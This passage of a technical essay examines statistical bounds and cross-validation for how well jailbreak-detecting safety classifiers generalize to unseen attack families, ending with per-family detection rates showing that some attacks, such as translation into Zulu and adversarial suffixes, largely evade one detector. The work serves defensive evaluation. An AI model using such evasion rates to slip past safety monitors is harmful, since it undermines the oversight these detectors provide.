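This weakens the bound considerably. With κ = 0.05, a bound of 1% on the average family becomes a bound of 45% on the next one, and a bound of 5% becomes more than 100%. Markov's inequality is simpler and gives 20% instead of 45%, because a non-negative quantity with an average of at most A exceeds A/κ with probability at most κ. Whenever the formula above gives a figure below 100%, Markov's inequality gives a lower one. The Chebyshev step is therefore worth taking only when there is separate evidence that the error rate varies little between families. If the classifier has the same error rate on every family, V is zero and a bound on the average covers each family, as Li and colleagues point out.

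Either way, the probability 2δ that the bound on the average fails adds to the probability κ that the new family is one of the unlucky ones. The step covers most families but not the worst one, although Li and colleagues present it as a route to worst-case performance.

### Can a better training method avoid the cost?

The simplest way to train on several families is to pool all the prompts and minimize the average error, ignoring which family each prompt came from. Researchers have proposed many methods that use the family labels to try to do better on new families. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets and found that simple pooling, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the state of the art on all of them.

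Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical explanation in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a 2024 rewrite of *Finding lost DG*. They study the excess risk, which is the trained classifier's error on new families minus that of the best classifier in F. With plain training, the average excess risk is at most the sum of the two complexity terms, which for typical sets of classifiers shrinks like 1/√(Km) + 1/√K.

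They then use two simple cases to bound how well any method could do against the hardest distribution over families. In the first, there is only one family, so the developer faces an ordinary learning problem with Km prompts. In the second, every family consists of a single prompt repeated m times, so the developer's Km prompts carry no more information than K prompts would. Combining the two cases gives a lower bound on the excess risk that shrinks at the same rate as the upper bound for plain training. A better method might improve the constants, but it can't improve the rate for all problems at once.

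A family of identical prompts is artificial, and a method could still do better on the families that occur in practice. Gouk and colleagues therefore also study two settings in which the families must resemble one another.

In the milder setting, the error rates of every classifier in F differ by at most a fixed number s between any two families. The average of the worst total gap is then at most 2 Rad + s, even when K is small, where Rad is the expected complexity on all Km prompts. The condition has to hold for every classifier in F, so a developer can't use the training data to pick out the classifiers that happen to satisfy it. But a developer can choose an architecture that makes it hold. Gouk and colleagues placed handwritten digits at different positions in a larger image and treated each position as a domain. When position was the main difference between domains, a network whose architecture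 ignores position needed very few training domains, while a network without this property needed many more. A safety classifier that decodes a prompt before judging it would have a similar advantage on families that differ only in their encoding, but not on a new kind of role-play.

The stricter setting requires that every family be able to produce any prompt that another family can, with probabilities that differ by at most a fixed factor. No term then depends on K alone, and a classifier with no training errors can generalize from a single family if the sample is large enough. Attack families hardly meet this requirement, since a collection of role-play jailbreaks written by people would almost never contain the odd strings of characters that an automated search can find.

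### An error in a later version of the theorem

The rewrite also changed the guarantee for the sample in hand. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, quote the new version as the existing state of the theory. It keeps two complexity terms but has a single term for luck, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

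5√(ln(3/δ) / 2Km).

This term can't be right, because it shrinks with the total number of prompts, so a developer with only a few families could make it arbitrarily small by collecting more prompts from them. A single fixed classifier is enough to show the problem. If it is the only classifier in F, both complexity terms are zero and the formula above is the whole bound on R₂ − R₀.

Suppose that the classifier catches every prompt from half of all families and misses every prompt from the other half, so R₂ is 50%. The developer has 4 families with 10,000 prompts from each. According to the formula, R₂ exceeds R₀ by at most 3.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. But R₀ is the share of the four families that the classifier misses. With probability 5/16, or about 31%, it misses at most one of them, and R₂ then exceeds R₀ by at least 25 points. The guarantee therefore fails in about 31% of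 cases, well above the 5% it allows. Collecting more prompts from each family would tighten the bound but would not make it fail less often.

The proof in the rewrite has two faults. Gouk and colleagues correctly bound the worst family-level gap averaged over all possible draws of K families, but then use this bound as if it held for the particular families sampled. In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues applied McDiarmid's inequality at this step, which is one source of their 1/√K term. The rewrite also treats all Km prompts as independent when it estimates the family-level complexity, although prompts from the same family are not independent.

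The part of the theorem about averages is correct, and the results on plain training rely only on that part. In the example, the gap averages zero over all possible draws of four families. Wang, Bai and colleagues copied the formula correctly, so the error was not theirs. The 2022 theorem is a better starting point for a guarantee about a particular collection of attacks. It holds in the example, but only because its last term is greater than 1.

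### Adding geometry

Wang, Bai and colleagues object instead that the earlier theory does not account for how similar the families are. In the McDiarmid step, replacing one family can change the worst gap by as much as 1/K because the new family could be anything. If all the families resemble each other, the change should be smaller.

The bound depends on two properties of the representation space, in which an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers and each family becomes a cloud of points. The first is the invariance, I, which is large when every family's cloud is close in density to the average of all the clouds. The second is c, a lower bound on the space's curvature. A sphere has positive curvature, and a smaller sphere has more of it. In a space with large positive curvature, two clouds with similar densities are also close in distance, meaning it takes little movement of points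 to turn one into the other. A classifier whose loss changes only gradually from point to point must then have similar error rates on the two clouds.

Under these assumptions, replacing one family changes the worst gap by at most 2√2/(K × I × √c). The term for luck in the draw of families becomes proportional to

√(ln(2/δ) / (K × I² × c)).

This term still shrinks only as the number of families grows. It can be smaller than its counterpart in the 2022 theorem, but the ordinary limit of 1/K already holds for losses between 0 and 1, so the geometry helps only if I² × c is greater than 8. Suppose there are 100 equally likely families whose clouds don't overlap. By the paper's definition, I is then 1/√99, or about 0.1, and the curvature c has to be above 792 for the new limit to improve on 1/K. The geometric term helps least when attack families have little in common, which is when a developer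 most needs a bound.

Shrinking the sphere raises the curvature, but it also crowds the points together, so the classifier has to separate harmful from harmless inputs over shorter distances. This makes it harder to keep the loss changing gradually, as the theorem requires. Wang, Bai and colleagues had a related problem. Training went badly on a single small sphere, which they attribute to the points being too close together, and they switched to several spheres with separate centres. In most of their tests of that design, the gap between training error and error on an unseen domain fell as the curvature rose. The main exception was when photographs were the unseen domain in a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The gap there was small at every curvature and showed no clear trend.

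All of these tests used images. No published paper appears to apply the two-level argument to safety classifiers by name, although nothing in the mathematics prevents it. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) comes closest, because it uses Rademacher complexity to study jailbreaks. It relates the complexity of linear classifiers to the number of dimensions in their input, and uses that complexity to measure how easily an attacker can find a direction in which to steer a language model. It argues that reducing the dimensions of the model's internal representation should therefore make such a direction harder to find. The paper gives no bound on a classifier's error on unseen attack families.

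## Can the bound be computed, and does it say anything at realistic sizes?

An error rate can't be higher than 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous. Suppose a developer has 12 attack families with 300 prompts from each, 3,600 in all, and wants to know the error on new families to within about 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The developer can turn the ghost-sample argument into a number in several ways.

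### The confidence term on its own

The quickest check doesn't involve the classifier at all. The last term in the theorem of Li and colleagues, for luck in the draw of families, depends only on K and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.025 and the term is

3√(ln 80 / 2K).

For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for a single classifier that the developer fixed before seeing any of the K families. The classifier's average losses on the families are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value R₂. Again with 95% confidence, R₂ exceeds their average by at most √(ln 20 / 2K).

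| Families (K) | Confidence term in the theorem | Hoeffding bound for one fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 150 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With 12 families, the confidence term alone makes the theorem's bound vacuous for every classifier. That term falls to 0.1 only near 2,000 families, about thirteen times as many as the fixed classifier needs. Most of the difference comes from the theorem's factor of 3.

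The developer can lower the term a little by treating all the prompts from a family as one observation, whose loss is their average. The K observations are independent draws from one source, so the classical proof bounds the total gap, R₂ − R₀, in one step. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to the worst gap minus the measured complexity, gives a term of 3√(ln 20 / 2K), or 1.06 for 12 families. If the developer can bound the complexity in advance instead of measuring it, the factor of 3 disappears and the term falls to 0.35.

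### Fitting random labels

The developer can measure the family-level complexity term, 2 Rad(F, K), by taking one prompt from each family, assigning the labels by coin toss, and training the classifier on them many times. The term is 1 minus twice the average error rate that the classifier reaches on those labels.

A linear probe is a common kind of safety classifier that takes little compute. It applies a weighted sum to a language model's internal activations. Suppose each prompt has 4,096 activations. A linear classifier can give 12 points in 4,096 dimensions any labels if the points are in general position, meaning that no point is a weighted combination of the others with weights adding up to 1. The probe therefore fits every set of coin tosses perfectly, so Rad(F, K) is 1/2 and the term is 1.

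With an intercept, the probe can do the same for up to 4,097 points. The family-level term therefore stays at 1 until the developer has more than 4,097 families. The 3,600 prompts are also below this limit, so the prompt-level term is 1 as well. With both confidence terms, the whole theorem comes to

R₂ ≤ R₀ + 1 + 1 + 0.07 + 1.28 = R₀ + 3.36.

The one-pass version gives R₀ + 2.06, which is no more useful.

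The procedure does give a sensible complexity when the set of classifiers is small enough. Suppose the developer has a finished scoring model and chooses only its threshold. On 12 prompts with different scores, the threshold can produce just 13 patterns of errors, and the complexity term is 0.39. A large neural network presents a further difficulty, because the definition requires the best possible fit to the random labels. If training stops short of that fit, the measured complexity is too low and the result may not be a valid bound.

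Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the random-label experiment on image classifiers in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). Standard networks fitted random labels perfectly on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The same architectures, when trained on the correct labels, classified most new images correctly. The Rademacher bound was therefore vacuous for networks that generalized well. Zhao makes the point more generally that a bound covering every classifier in F can be valid but numerically loose.

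Restricting F to the classifiers that training produces doesn't always make the bound informative. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases in which every bound of this type stays close to 1 even after this restriction, although the true error is small. Much of the later work has therefore dropped the supremum over F.

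### Limiting the probe's weights

For a linear probe there is a simpler remedy, which is to limit the length of its weight vector. Let that length be at most B, and let every list of activations have length at most r, so that scores lie between −Br and Br. The right-or-wrong loss has to give way to a margin loss. It is 0 if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least γ, 1 if it is on the wrong side, and in between for narrow decisions. A standard calculation then gives

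2 Rad(F, K) ≤ 2Br / (γ√K).

The bound no longer depends on the number of activations, so a probe with a million of them could have the same bound. It depends instead on the ratio Br/γ, which can't usefully be below 1 because no score could then clear the margin. At a ratio of exactly 1, the complexity term for 12 families is 0.58. The developer knows this limit in advance, so the confidence term is 0.35 and the total is 0.93, only just below 1. To keep R₀ at zero, the classifier would also have to place every prompt as far from the threshold as the weights allow. At a ratio of 5, which is still generous, it takes 100 families to bring the complexity term alone down to 1 and 10,000 to bring it down to 0.1.

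*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proves a sharper result for linear classifiers, in which the main term shrinks when few training examples fall inside the margin. The proof leaves its constants unspecified, so it shows how fast the bound falls but not its value for 12 families.

Limiting the weights can still help where the bound is vacuous. In further tests of their linear image classifiers, Li and colleagues trained on three domains at a time, which makes the theorem's last term 2.56. They chose the strength of the penalty on the weights in two ways, by accuracy on new images from the training domains and by accuracy on a domain left out of training. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, using the left-out domain led them to choose a stronger penalty and raised accuracy at an unseen location from 38.8% to 45.4%. On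 another benchmark, VLCS, the way they chose the penalty made almost no difference.

They also measured the complexity of small two-layer networks from the size of their weights. They left out constant factors, so their figures can be used to rank the networks but not to compute the bound.

The predicted effect of K also appears at sizes where the theorem is vacuous. Wang, Bai and colleagues varied the number of training domains from one to three and found that the gap to an unseen domain usually shrank as they added domains.

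### Splitting the families in two

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi proposed the maximum discrepancy, the comparison of two halves of the real data, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* (2002). For attack families the procedure is:

1. Split the 12 families at random into two groups of six.
2. Reverse the labels in one group, so that its attacks count as harmless, and leave the other group alone.
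3. Retrain the classifier on all the prompts and let e be its lowest error rate on the altered labels.
4. Calculate 1 − 2e, which is the largest difference that any classifier in F has between its error rates on the two groups.

Computing the maximum discrepancy takes one ordinary training run per split, and the developer can average over several splits. A lemma in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) implies that the expected worst gap is at most the expected maximum discrepancy, with no factor of 2. But halving the sample can cancel the benefit of removing that factor. In the earlier example of two useless classifiers and four prompts, the maximum discrepancy averages 0.375, the same as the symmetrization bound.

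For the developer with 12 families, whether the bound is informative depends on how well the classifier can tell the groups apart. The unrestricted probe can fit any labels on 3,600 prompts, so e is 0 and the discrepancy is 1. Collecting more prompts from the same families would eventually stop it from fitting arbitrary labels, but these labels follow the boundaries between families, and probes are good at recognising which data set a prompt comes from. A probe that put 95% of the prompts in the right group would still have a discrepancy of 0.9. McDiarmid's inequality then adds the same 1.06 as before. *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (2019) suggests the estimate should be appropriate for large samples, but this one has only six families in each group.

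### Choosing from a short list

The bound is tighter if the developer trains on other data and uses the 12 families only to choose among finished candidates, say 100 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). The direct bound for the best of M candidates, with families in place of prompts, is √(ln M / (2K)). For M = 100 and K = 12 it is 0.44, so the chosen checkpoint's error on new families is on average at most 44 percentage points above its error on the 12 families. For a guarantee with 95% confidence, the bound rises to 0.56, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 380 families.

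The bound doesn't cover checkpoints trained on the 12 families themselves, because the list of candidates then depends on the families. It also assumes the worst case for how the candidates are related, so it counts 100 successive checkpoints as 100 unrelated classifiers. Successive checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, which makes the winner less likely to have scored best by luck.

The bound is better when the developer is choosing only a threshold. With one randomly chosen prompt from each family, the developer has 12 independent scores, and the miss rate at a threshold is the probability that such a score falls below it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in this probability at every threshold at once. At 95% confidence, its one-sided form gives √(ln 20 / (2K)), which is 0.35 for K = 12. This equals the bound for a single fixed classifier, so choosing among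 infinitely many thresholds does not loosen it.

### Short descriptions and language models

A list need not treat its members equally. Before seeing the families, the developer can give each candidate a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With 95% confidence, every candidate then satisfies

R₂(f) ≤ R₀(f) + √((ln(1/w) + ln 20) / 2K).

A weight of w corresponds to a description of log₂(1/w) bits, so candidates with shorter descriptions get tighter bounds. For 12 families, the added term is below 1 only if the description is at most 30 bits long, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to continuous sets of classifiers by adding a term that grows as training moves further from a distribution fixed in advance. Dziugaite and Roy used one in 2017 to get bounds well below 1 for small networks that classified handwritten digits.

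The same approach suits a language model that classifies prompts according to written instructions, when the developer optimizes only the instructions. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies bounds for optimized instructions. It warns that a bound can be vacuous when data are scarce, because there are so many possible texts, and recommends a prior that favours plausible ones. For example, instructions of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take 312 bits if all texts get equal weight, but might take only 60 bits with a language model as the prior.

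| Description of the instructions | Added term for 3,600 independent prompts | Added term for 12 families |
|---|---|---|
| 312 bits | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| 60 bits | 0.08 | 1.4 |

The better prior makes a good prompt-level bound, but the family-level bound remains vacuous.

Researchers have also found informative bounds for whole language models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss in predicting the next token. It measures complexity by the number of active features in a learned dictionary, on the order of 10,000, instead of the billion or so weights. The loss is in bits, and guessing uniformly over the vocabulary sets the level at which the bound becomes vacuous:

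| Model | Measured loss | Bound, calibration size 200,000 | Bound, calibration size 32,000 | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43–6.44 | 13.60 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

With the larger calibration set, both bounds beat guessing, but they are about twice the measured loss, and GPT-2's beats guessing by less than one bit. With the smaller set of 32,000, GPT-2's bound is vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) looks for such bounds for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. A bound on next-token loss does not bound the rate of missed attacks, but these results show how much data the methods need. They become informative with tens or hundreds of thousands of observations, and the developer has 12 observations for bounding the error on new attack families.

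### Hiding which families the developer used

A bound on the worst classifier in F ignores how the developer picks one. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, kept the ghost sample but replaced the supremum with a property of the training method. Draw n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into training. The other member is the ghost. Now show someone all 2n examples and the trained classifier, but not the coins. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount of information that the classifier gives about the coins. For losses between 0 and 1,

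|expected gap| ≤ √(2 × CMI / n).

If the classifier is independent of its training data, the CMI is zero and so is the bound. If the classifier reveals every coin, the CMI is at its maximum of n bits. The formula uses nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats.

If the developer in the four-prompt example keeps the better of the two classifiers and breaks ties by flipping a coin, the choice gives 0.26 natural units of information about which prompts were real, so the bound is 0.36. This is slightly tighter than the 0.375 from symmetrization, but nearly twice the true gap of 0.1875.

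For attack families, each pair consists of two whole families, and n becomes K. Suppose that the trained classifier reveals with certainty which family the developer used in some of the 12 pairs, and gives no information about the rest:

| Pairs revealed, out of 12 | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 1.18 |

Only the share of pairs revealed matters, so 120 families with 10 revealed also give 0.34. A bound of 0.1 requires the classifier to reveal less than 1% of the maximum. A probe that has learned the signature of a jailbreak template will score that family much more confidently than its ghost partner, which is enough to reveal the pair. When the training error is zero, another, tighter formula from Steinke and Zakynthinou bounds the expected error on new families by 3 × CMI / K. With one pair in 12 revealed, this bound is 0.17.

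The developer can choose a training method that limits the information. A training method is differentially private with parameter ε if replacing one family multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Steinke and Zakynthinou's results imply that the expected gap is then at most ε, however few families there are. With ε = 0.1, the developer gets the desired bound of 0.1 from 12 families. But replacing all 12 families would then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^1.2, or about 3.3. The classifier can have learned very little from them, so its error on known families will be high unless it was already accurate before training.

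Steinke and Zakynthinou point out two further weaknesses of CMI that matter for safety work. CMI is an average, so it is not very sensitive to rare failures. A method that overfits completely in one training run out of a hundred has only about 1% of the maximum CMI. The CMI values of separate analyses also don't add up properly when a developer reuses the same data and lets each result guide the next analysis, as people do when they tune a filter.

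### Measuring the information

Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning*, extended CMI to two levels for systems that learn from many related tasks. They drew twice as many tasks as needed and twice as many examples per task, and hid which ones the system used. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (2022) bounds the gap within tasks and the gap between tasks in turn, and *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) needs fewer ghost variables. The version by Wang, Long and Mao for federated learning fits attack families most directly:

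|expected total gap| ≤ √(2 × I_family / K) + √(2 × I_prompt / Km).

I_family measures how much the classifier reveals about which family of each pair was used in training, and I_prompt measures the same for prompts. There is also a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw. With 12 families and 95% confidence, its family-level term is 0.88 even if the classifier reveals nothing.

It is hard to measure how much information millions of weights contain about a set of coin tosses. A version of the bound that is easier to compute uses only the classifier's losses on the two members of each pair. The earlier classifier misses 3% of fresh attacks from known families and 15% from new ones. If its errors on the two members are independent, the loss-based bound on the family-level gap is about 0.30, while the true gap is 0.12. This bound is informative, but it depends on both error rates,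 and subtracting one from the other already gives the true gap.

Wang, Long and Mao tested loss-based bounds on the image benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 to 50 clients in training. The bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured gap. The tests took 720 full training runs with small networks, and most clients had images from only two classes. Each setting had 45 runs but only three draws of participating clients, which is little data for estimating the family-level information. The procedure also requires as many clients outside training as inside it, with labelled data from all of them. For a safety classifier, the clients outside training would be real attack families that the developer has collected and set aside.

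*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) applied a CMI estimate to a larger model, a vision transformer trained on photographs of faces, and got a worse result. With ten pairs per sample and seven training runs for each choice within a pair, the estimate was much larger than the observed gap at every sample size. The paper calls it a proxy because an information estimate from so few runs can be biased and may not be an upper bound.

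*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) orders the loss-based versions from loosest to tightest. The tightest characterises the gap exactly, so computing it is no easier than finding the gap. The paper also reviews a leave-one-out version, which uses K + 1 families and hides only which one was left out. With 12 training families, this takes 13 training runs, whereas the standard version has 4,096 possible sequences of coin tosses. The leave-one-out bound is looser, at 1.23 if the classifier reveals the missing family. But each of the 13 runs produces an error rate on a real family the classifier has never seen, and their average estimates R₂ without any bound.

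## Can the gap be estimated directly by holding out real families?

The symmetrization bounds are loose mainly because they cover the worst classifier in F. A developer uses one training method, and for that method the ghost comparison gives the expected gap exactly. The developer can also run this comparison as an experiment on real attack families.

### From a bound to an equality

Let f be the classifier that the method produces from K families. Draw one ghost family from μ, with m prompts. The ghost family had no influence on f, so the error of f on its prompts equals R₂(f) on average. If the method ignores the order of the families, the expected error of f is the same on every family it trained on, so any one of them, say family k, can represent them all. Therefore

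E[R₂(f) − R₀(f)] = E[error of f on the ghost family − error of f on family k].

The right-hand side has no supremum, so the proof needs no inequality.

Now let g be the classifier that the same method produces when the ghost family replaces family k in training. As in the symmetrization proof, exchanging the two families changes no probabilities. The exchange turns the error of f on family k into the error of g on the ghost family:

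E[R₂(f) − R₀(f)] = E[error of f on the ghost family − error of g on the ghost family].

Both errors are now measured on the same prompts, but only one of the classifiers was trained on them. The expected gap is the resulting difference in their expected errors. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) proves this equality for single examples by the same renaming. The proof also works for whole families if they are drawn independently from μ.

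In the earlier case of four prompts and two useless classifiers, the developer kept the classifier that scored better. Its error rate on a ghost prompt is 0.5, or 0.3125 if the ghost prompt is one of the four used to choose. The difference, 0.1875, is the true gap, while symmetrization gave 0.375.

This equality covers the total gap because g trained on the very prompts in the test. To isolate the family-level gap, the developer tests both classifiers on fresh prompts from the ghost family, which g did not train on either:

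E[R₂(f) − R₁(f)] = E[L(f, Q) − L(g, Q)], where Q is the ghost family.

For the phrase-matching classifier described earlier, this experiment gives the correct gap of 1, because the classifier catches the ghost family's prompts only if that family was in its training data.

### Algorithmic stability

The equality connects the gap to algorithmic stability, which is how little a method's output changes when its training data change slightly. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's strictest version, a method has uniform stability β if removing any one training example changes the loss on any possible example by at most β. Replacing an example is one removal plus one addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β, and the expected gap is therefore at most 2β. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that several methods that penalize complexity, including support vector machines and ridge regression, are stable in this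 sense, with β inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

When each example is a whole family, β is the largest change in loss that removing one family can cause. For the phrase-matching classifier, β is 1. A heavily penalized probe may have a much smaller β, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that unseen domains require stronger penalties. But a classifier that ignores its training data is perfectly stable and has no gap, even if it misses many attacks.

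### Leave-one-family-out

Replacing a family requires a spare, but a developer with only K families can use each in turn as the ghost, training on the other K − 1 and testing on the one left out. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that the average error from this procedure equals, in expectation, the true risk of a classifier trained on one example fewer. Li and colleagues recommend this procedure when there are few domains, and a single set of held-out domains when there are many. They call estimates from held-out prompts of known domains optimistically biased.

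To measure the family-level gap, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Define the families before training anything, by attack method or by source. If one method is split into several families, leaving one out is an easier test than a new method would be.
2. Remove near-duplicates across families. Otherwise the classifier may train on a template that is supposed to be new to it.
3. Set aside some prompts from every family for testing only.
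4. Choose a false-alarm rate and a sample of harmless traffic, and fix the rule for setting the threshold. The same rule then gives each trained classifier its own threshold.
5. Train K times, leaving out a different family each time. Choose the penalty, the stopping point and all other settings using only the remaining families.
6. Test every classifier on the reserved prompts from all K families, and subtract the error on known families from the error on left-out ones.
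7. Report the mean and the spread over families, along with each family's own result.

With three families, the miss rates might look like this:

| Training data | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | **40%** | 4% | 6% |
| Without B | 2% | **10%** | 8% |
| Without C | 4% | 2% | **25%** |

The bold figures are for left-out families and average 25%. The others are for known families and average 4.3%, so the estimated gap is 20.7 percentage points. Each column also gives the gap for one family: 37 points for A, 7 for B and 18 for C. Comparing each family with itself keeps differences in difficulty between families from distorting the result. This requires no extra training runs, because the K classifiers already supply both kinds of score.

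### Bias and overlapping training sets

A classifier trained on 11 families usually does a little worse on new attacks than one trained on 12, so leave-one-family-out tends to overstate the error of the final classifier, which the developer trains on all 12. If the error on new families is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of training families, the estimate is about 4% too high in relative terms, so a true miss rate of 15% would appear as 15.7%. Leaving out three families at a time reduces the number of training runs from 12 to 4, but the estimate is then about 15% too high in relative terms.

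If the developer uses the left-out scores to choose settings and then reports the best score, this causes a larger error in the other direction. The fifth step therefore uses only the remaining families to choose settings.

The uncertainty of the mean is harder to estimate. If the K left-out errors were independent, the standard error would be their standard deviation divided by √K. But with 12 families, any two training sets share 10 of their 11 families, and each left-out family helps to train the other 11 classifiers. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, work out the consequences for ordinary cross-validation. When each family counts as one observation, their formula becomes

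variance of the mean = σ²/K + γ × (K − 1)/K,

where σ² is the variance of one left-out error and γ is the covariance between two of them. The term with σ² shrinks as K grows, but averaging does nothing to reduce γ. With 12 families and a correlation of just 0.1 between the errors, the correct interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the usual one.

The correlation can't be measured from the data, because it moves all the errors up or down together and one round of cross-validation produces only one mean. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator of the variance of that mean is unbiased for every distribution, and the proof covers the leave-one-out case. In their simulations with outliers, the covariance between test blocks contributed about as much to the total variance as the variance of the individual errors.

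Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, measured this effect in a simulated classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model in hand. A leave-one-family-out score is likewise best understood as a measure of the training method, and may not show that the deployed classifier was trained on an unlucky collection of families.

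Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside each training set to see how much the estimate varies. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that this requires many runs of cross-validation, each with many model fits. With 12 families, even one complete pass takes 78 training runs, 12 that leave out one family and 66 that leave out two. That is easy for a linear probe but takes a lot of compute for a classifier with billions of parameters.

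### Twelve families and one detector

A published test shows how wide the intervals are in practice. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one that looks for improbable text, on four older open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks came from twelve jailbreak families, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors.

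One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. The harmful ones come from three collections outside the twelve families, so all twelve families are new to the detector, and its detection rate on each is a new-family score without any retraining. This also avoids the problem of overlapping training sets.

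Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold in two ways, each time aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. When they used 200 curated instructions, MTK on Llama-2 detected 96.5% of attacks, averaged over the families. But it also flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages. With a threshold based on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was 5.4%, and mean detection was only 57.0%. These are the results by family with the second threshold:

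| Family | Kind of attack | Prompts | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Jailbreaks found in the wild | 80 | 96.3% |
| AutoDAN | Evolved templates | 500 | 93.6% |
| TAP | Refinement by an attacking model | 50 | 80.0% |
| PAIR | Refinement by an attacking model | 500 | 76.8% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5) | Persuasive paraphrase | 19 | 73.7% |
| PAP (GPT-4) | Persuasive paraphrase | 44 | 68.2% |
| DrAttack | Request broken into parts | 500 | 58.4% |
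| JailJudge | Prompts from one collection | 500 | 54.8% |
| nanoGCG | Optimized suffix | 42 | 42.9% |
| PAP (Llama-2) | Persuasive paraphrase | 37 | 24.3% |
| SAA | Adversarial suffix | 500 | 11.4% |
| Zulu | Translation into Zulu | 500 | 3.4% |

The mean of the twelve rates is 0.570 and their standard deviation is 0.308. If the families are independent draws, the standard error of the mean is 0.308/√12, or 0.089. The multiplier for a 95% interval from 12 observations is 2.20, which gives ±0.20, so mean detection on new families could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

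Treating all 3,272 prompts as independent would give ±0.02, a tenth of that width. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this mistake in tests of language models and recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. These add the covariance between questions in the same group and assume only that the groups are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one.

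For the twelve attack families, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.123, about 14 times the naive figure of 0.009. This is the standard error of the detection rate over all prompts, which is 51%. That rate is lower than the mean over families because six families supply 3,000 of the prompts, and the detector misses nearly every prompt in two of those six. The formula is reliable only with many groups, so with 12 it is a rough guide.

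Unlimited prompts from the same families would shrink the interval for the mean only from ±0.196 to ±0.193. Reducing it to ±0.10 would take about 40 families with the same spread. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires roughly 2,000 families for its confidence term alone, but it does not assume, as this calculation does, that the mean is roughly normally distributed.

An operator facing one new jailbreak needs an interval for the next family, not for the mean. It has to include the spread between families as well as the uncertainty about the mean:

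0.570 ± 2.20 × 0.308 × √(1 + 1/12) = 0.570 ± 0.71.

Detection rates lie between 0% and 100%, so this interval excludes no possible value. Lowering the confidence level to 80% gives an interval from 13% to 100%. The normal approximation is crude here, but no reasonable method would give a narrow interval when the observed rates range from 3% to 96%.

Tehabsim and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling prompts within the observed families, and they state that these intervals do not measure generalization to unseen jailbreak strategies. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions and has wider intervals.

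The ±0.20 also leaves out uncertainty about the threshold, which affects all twelve rates at once. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold, false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%. The rise in SAA detection alone would raise the mean by more than 7 points. The interval also assumes that the families are independent, although three of them are versions of the same paraphrasing attack.

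### The missing in-family score

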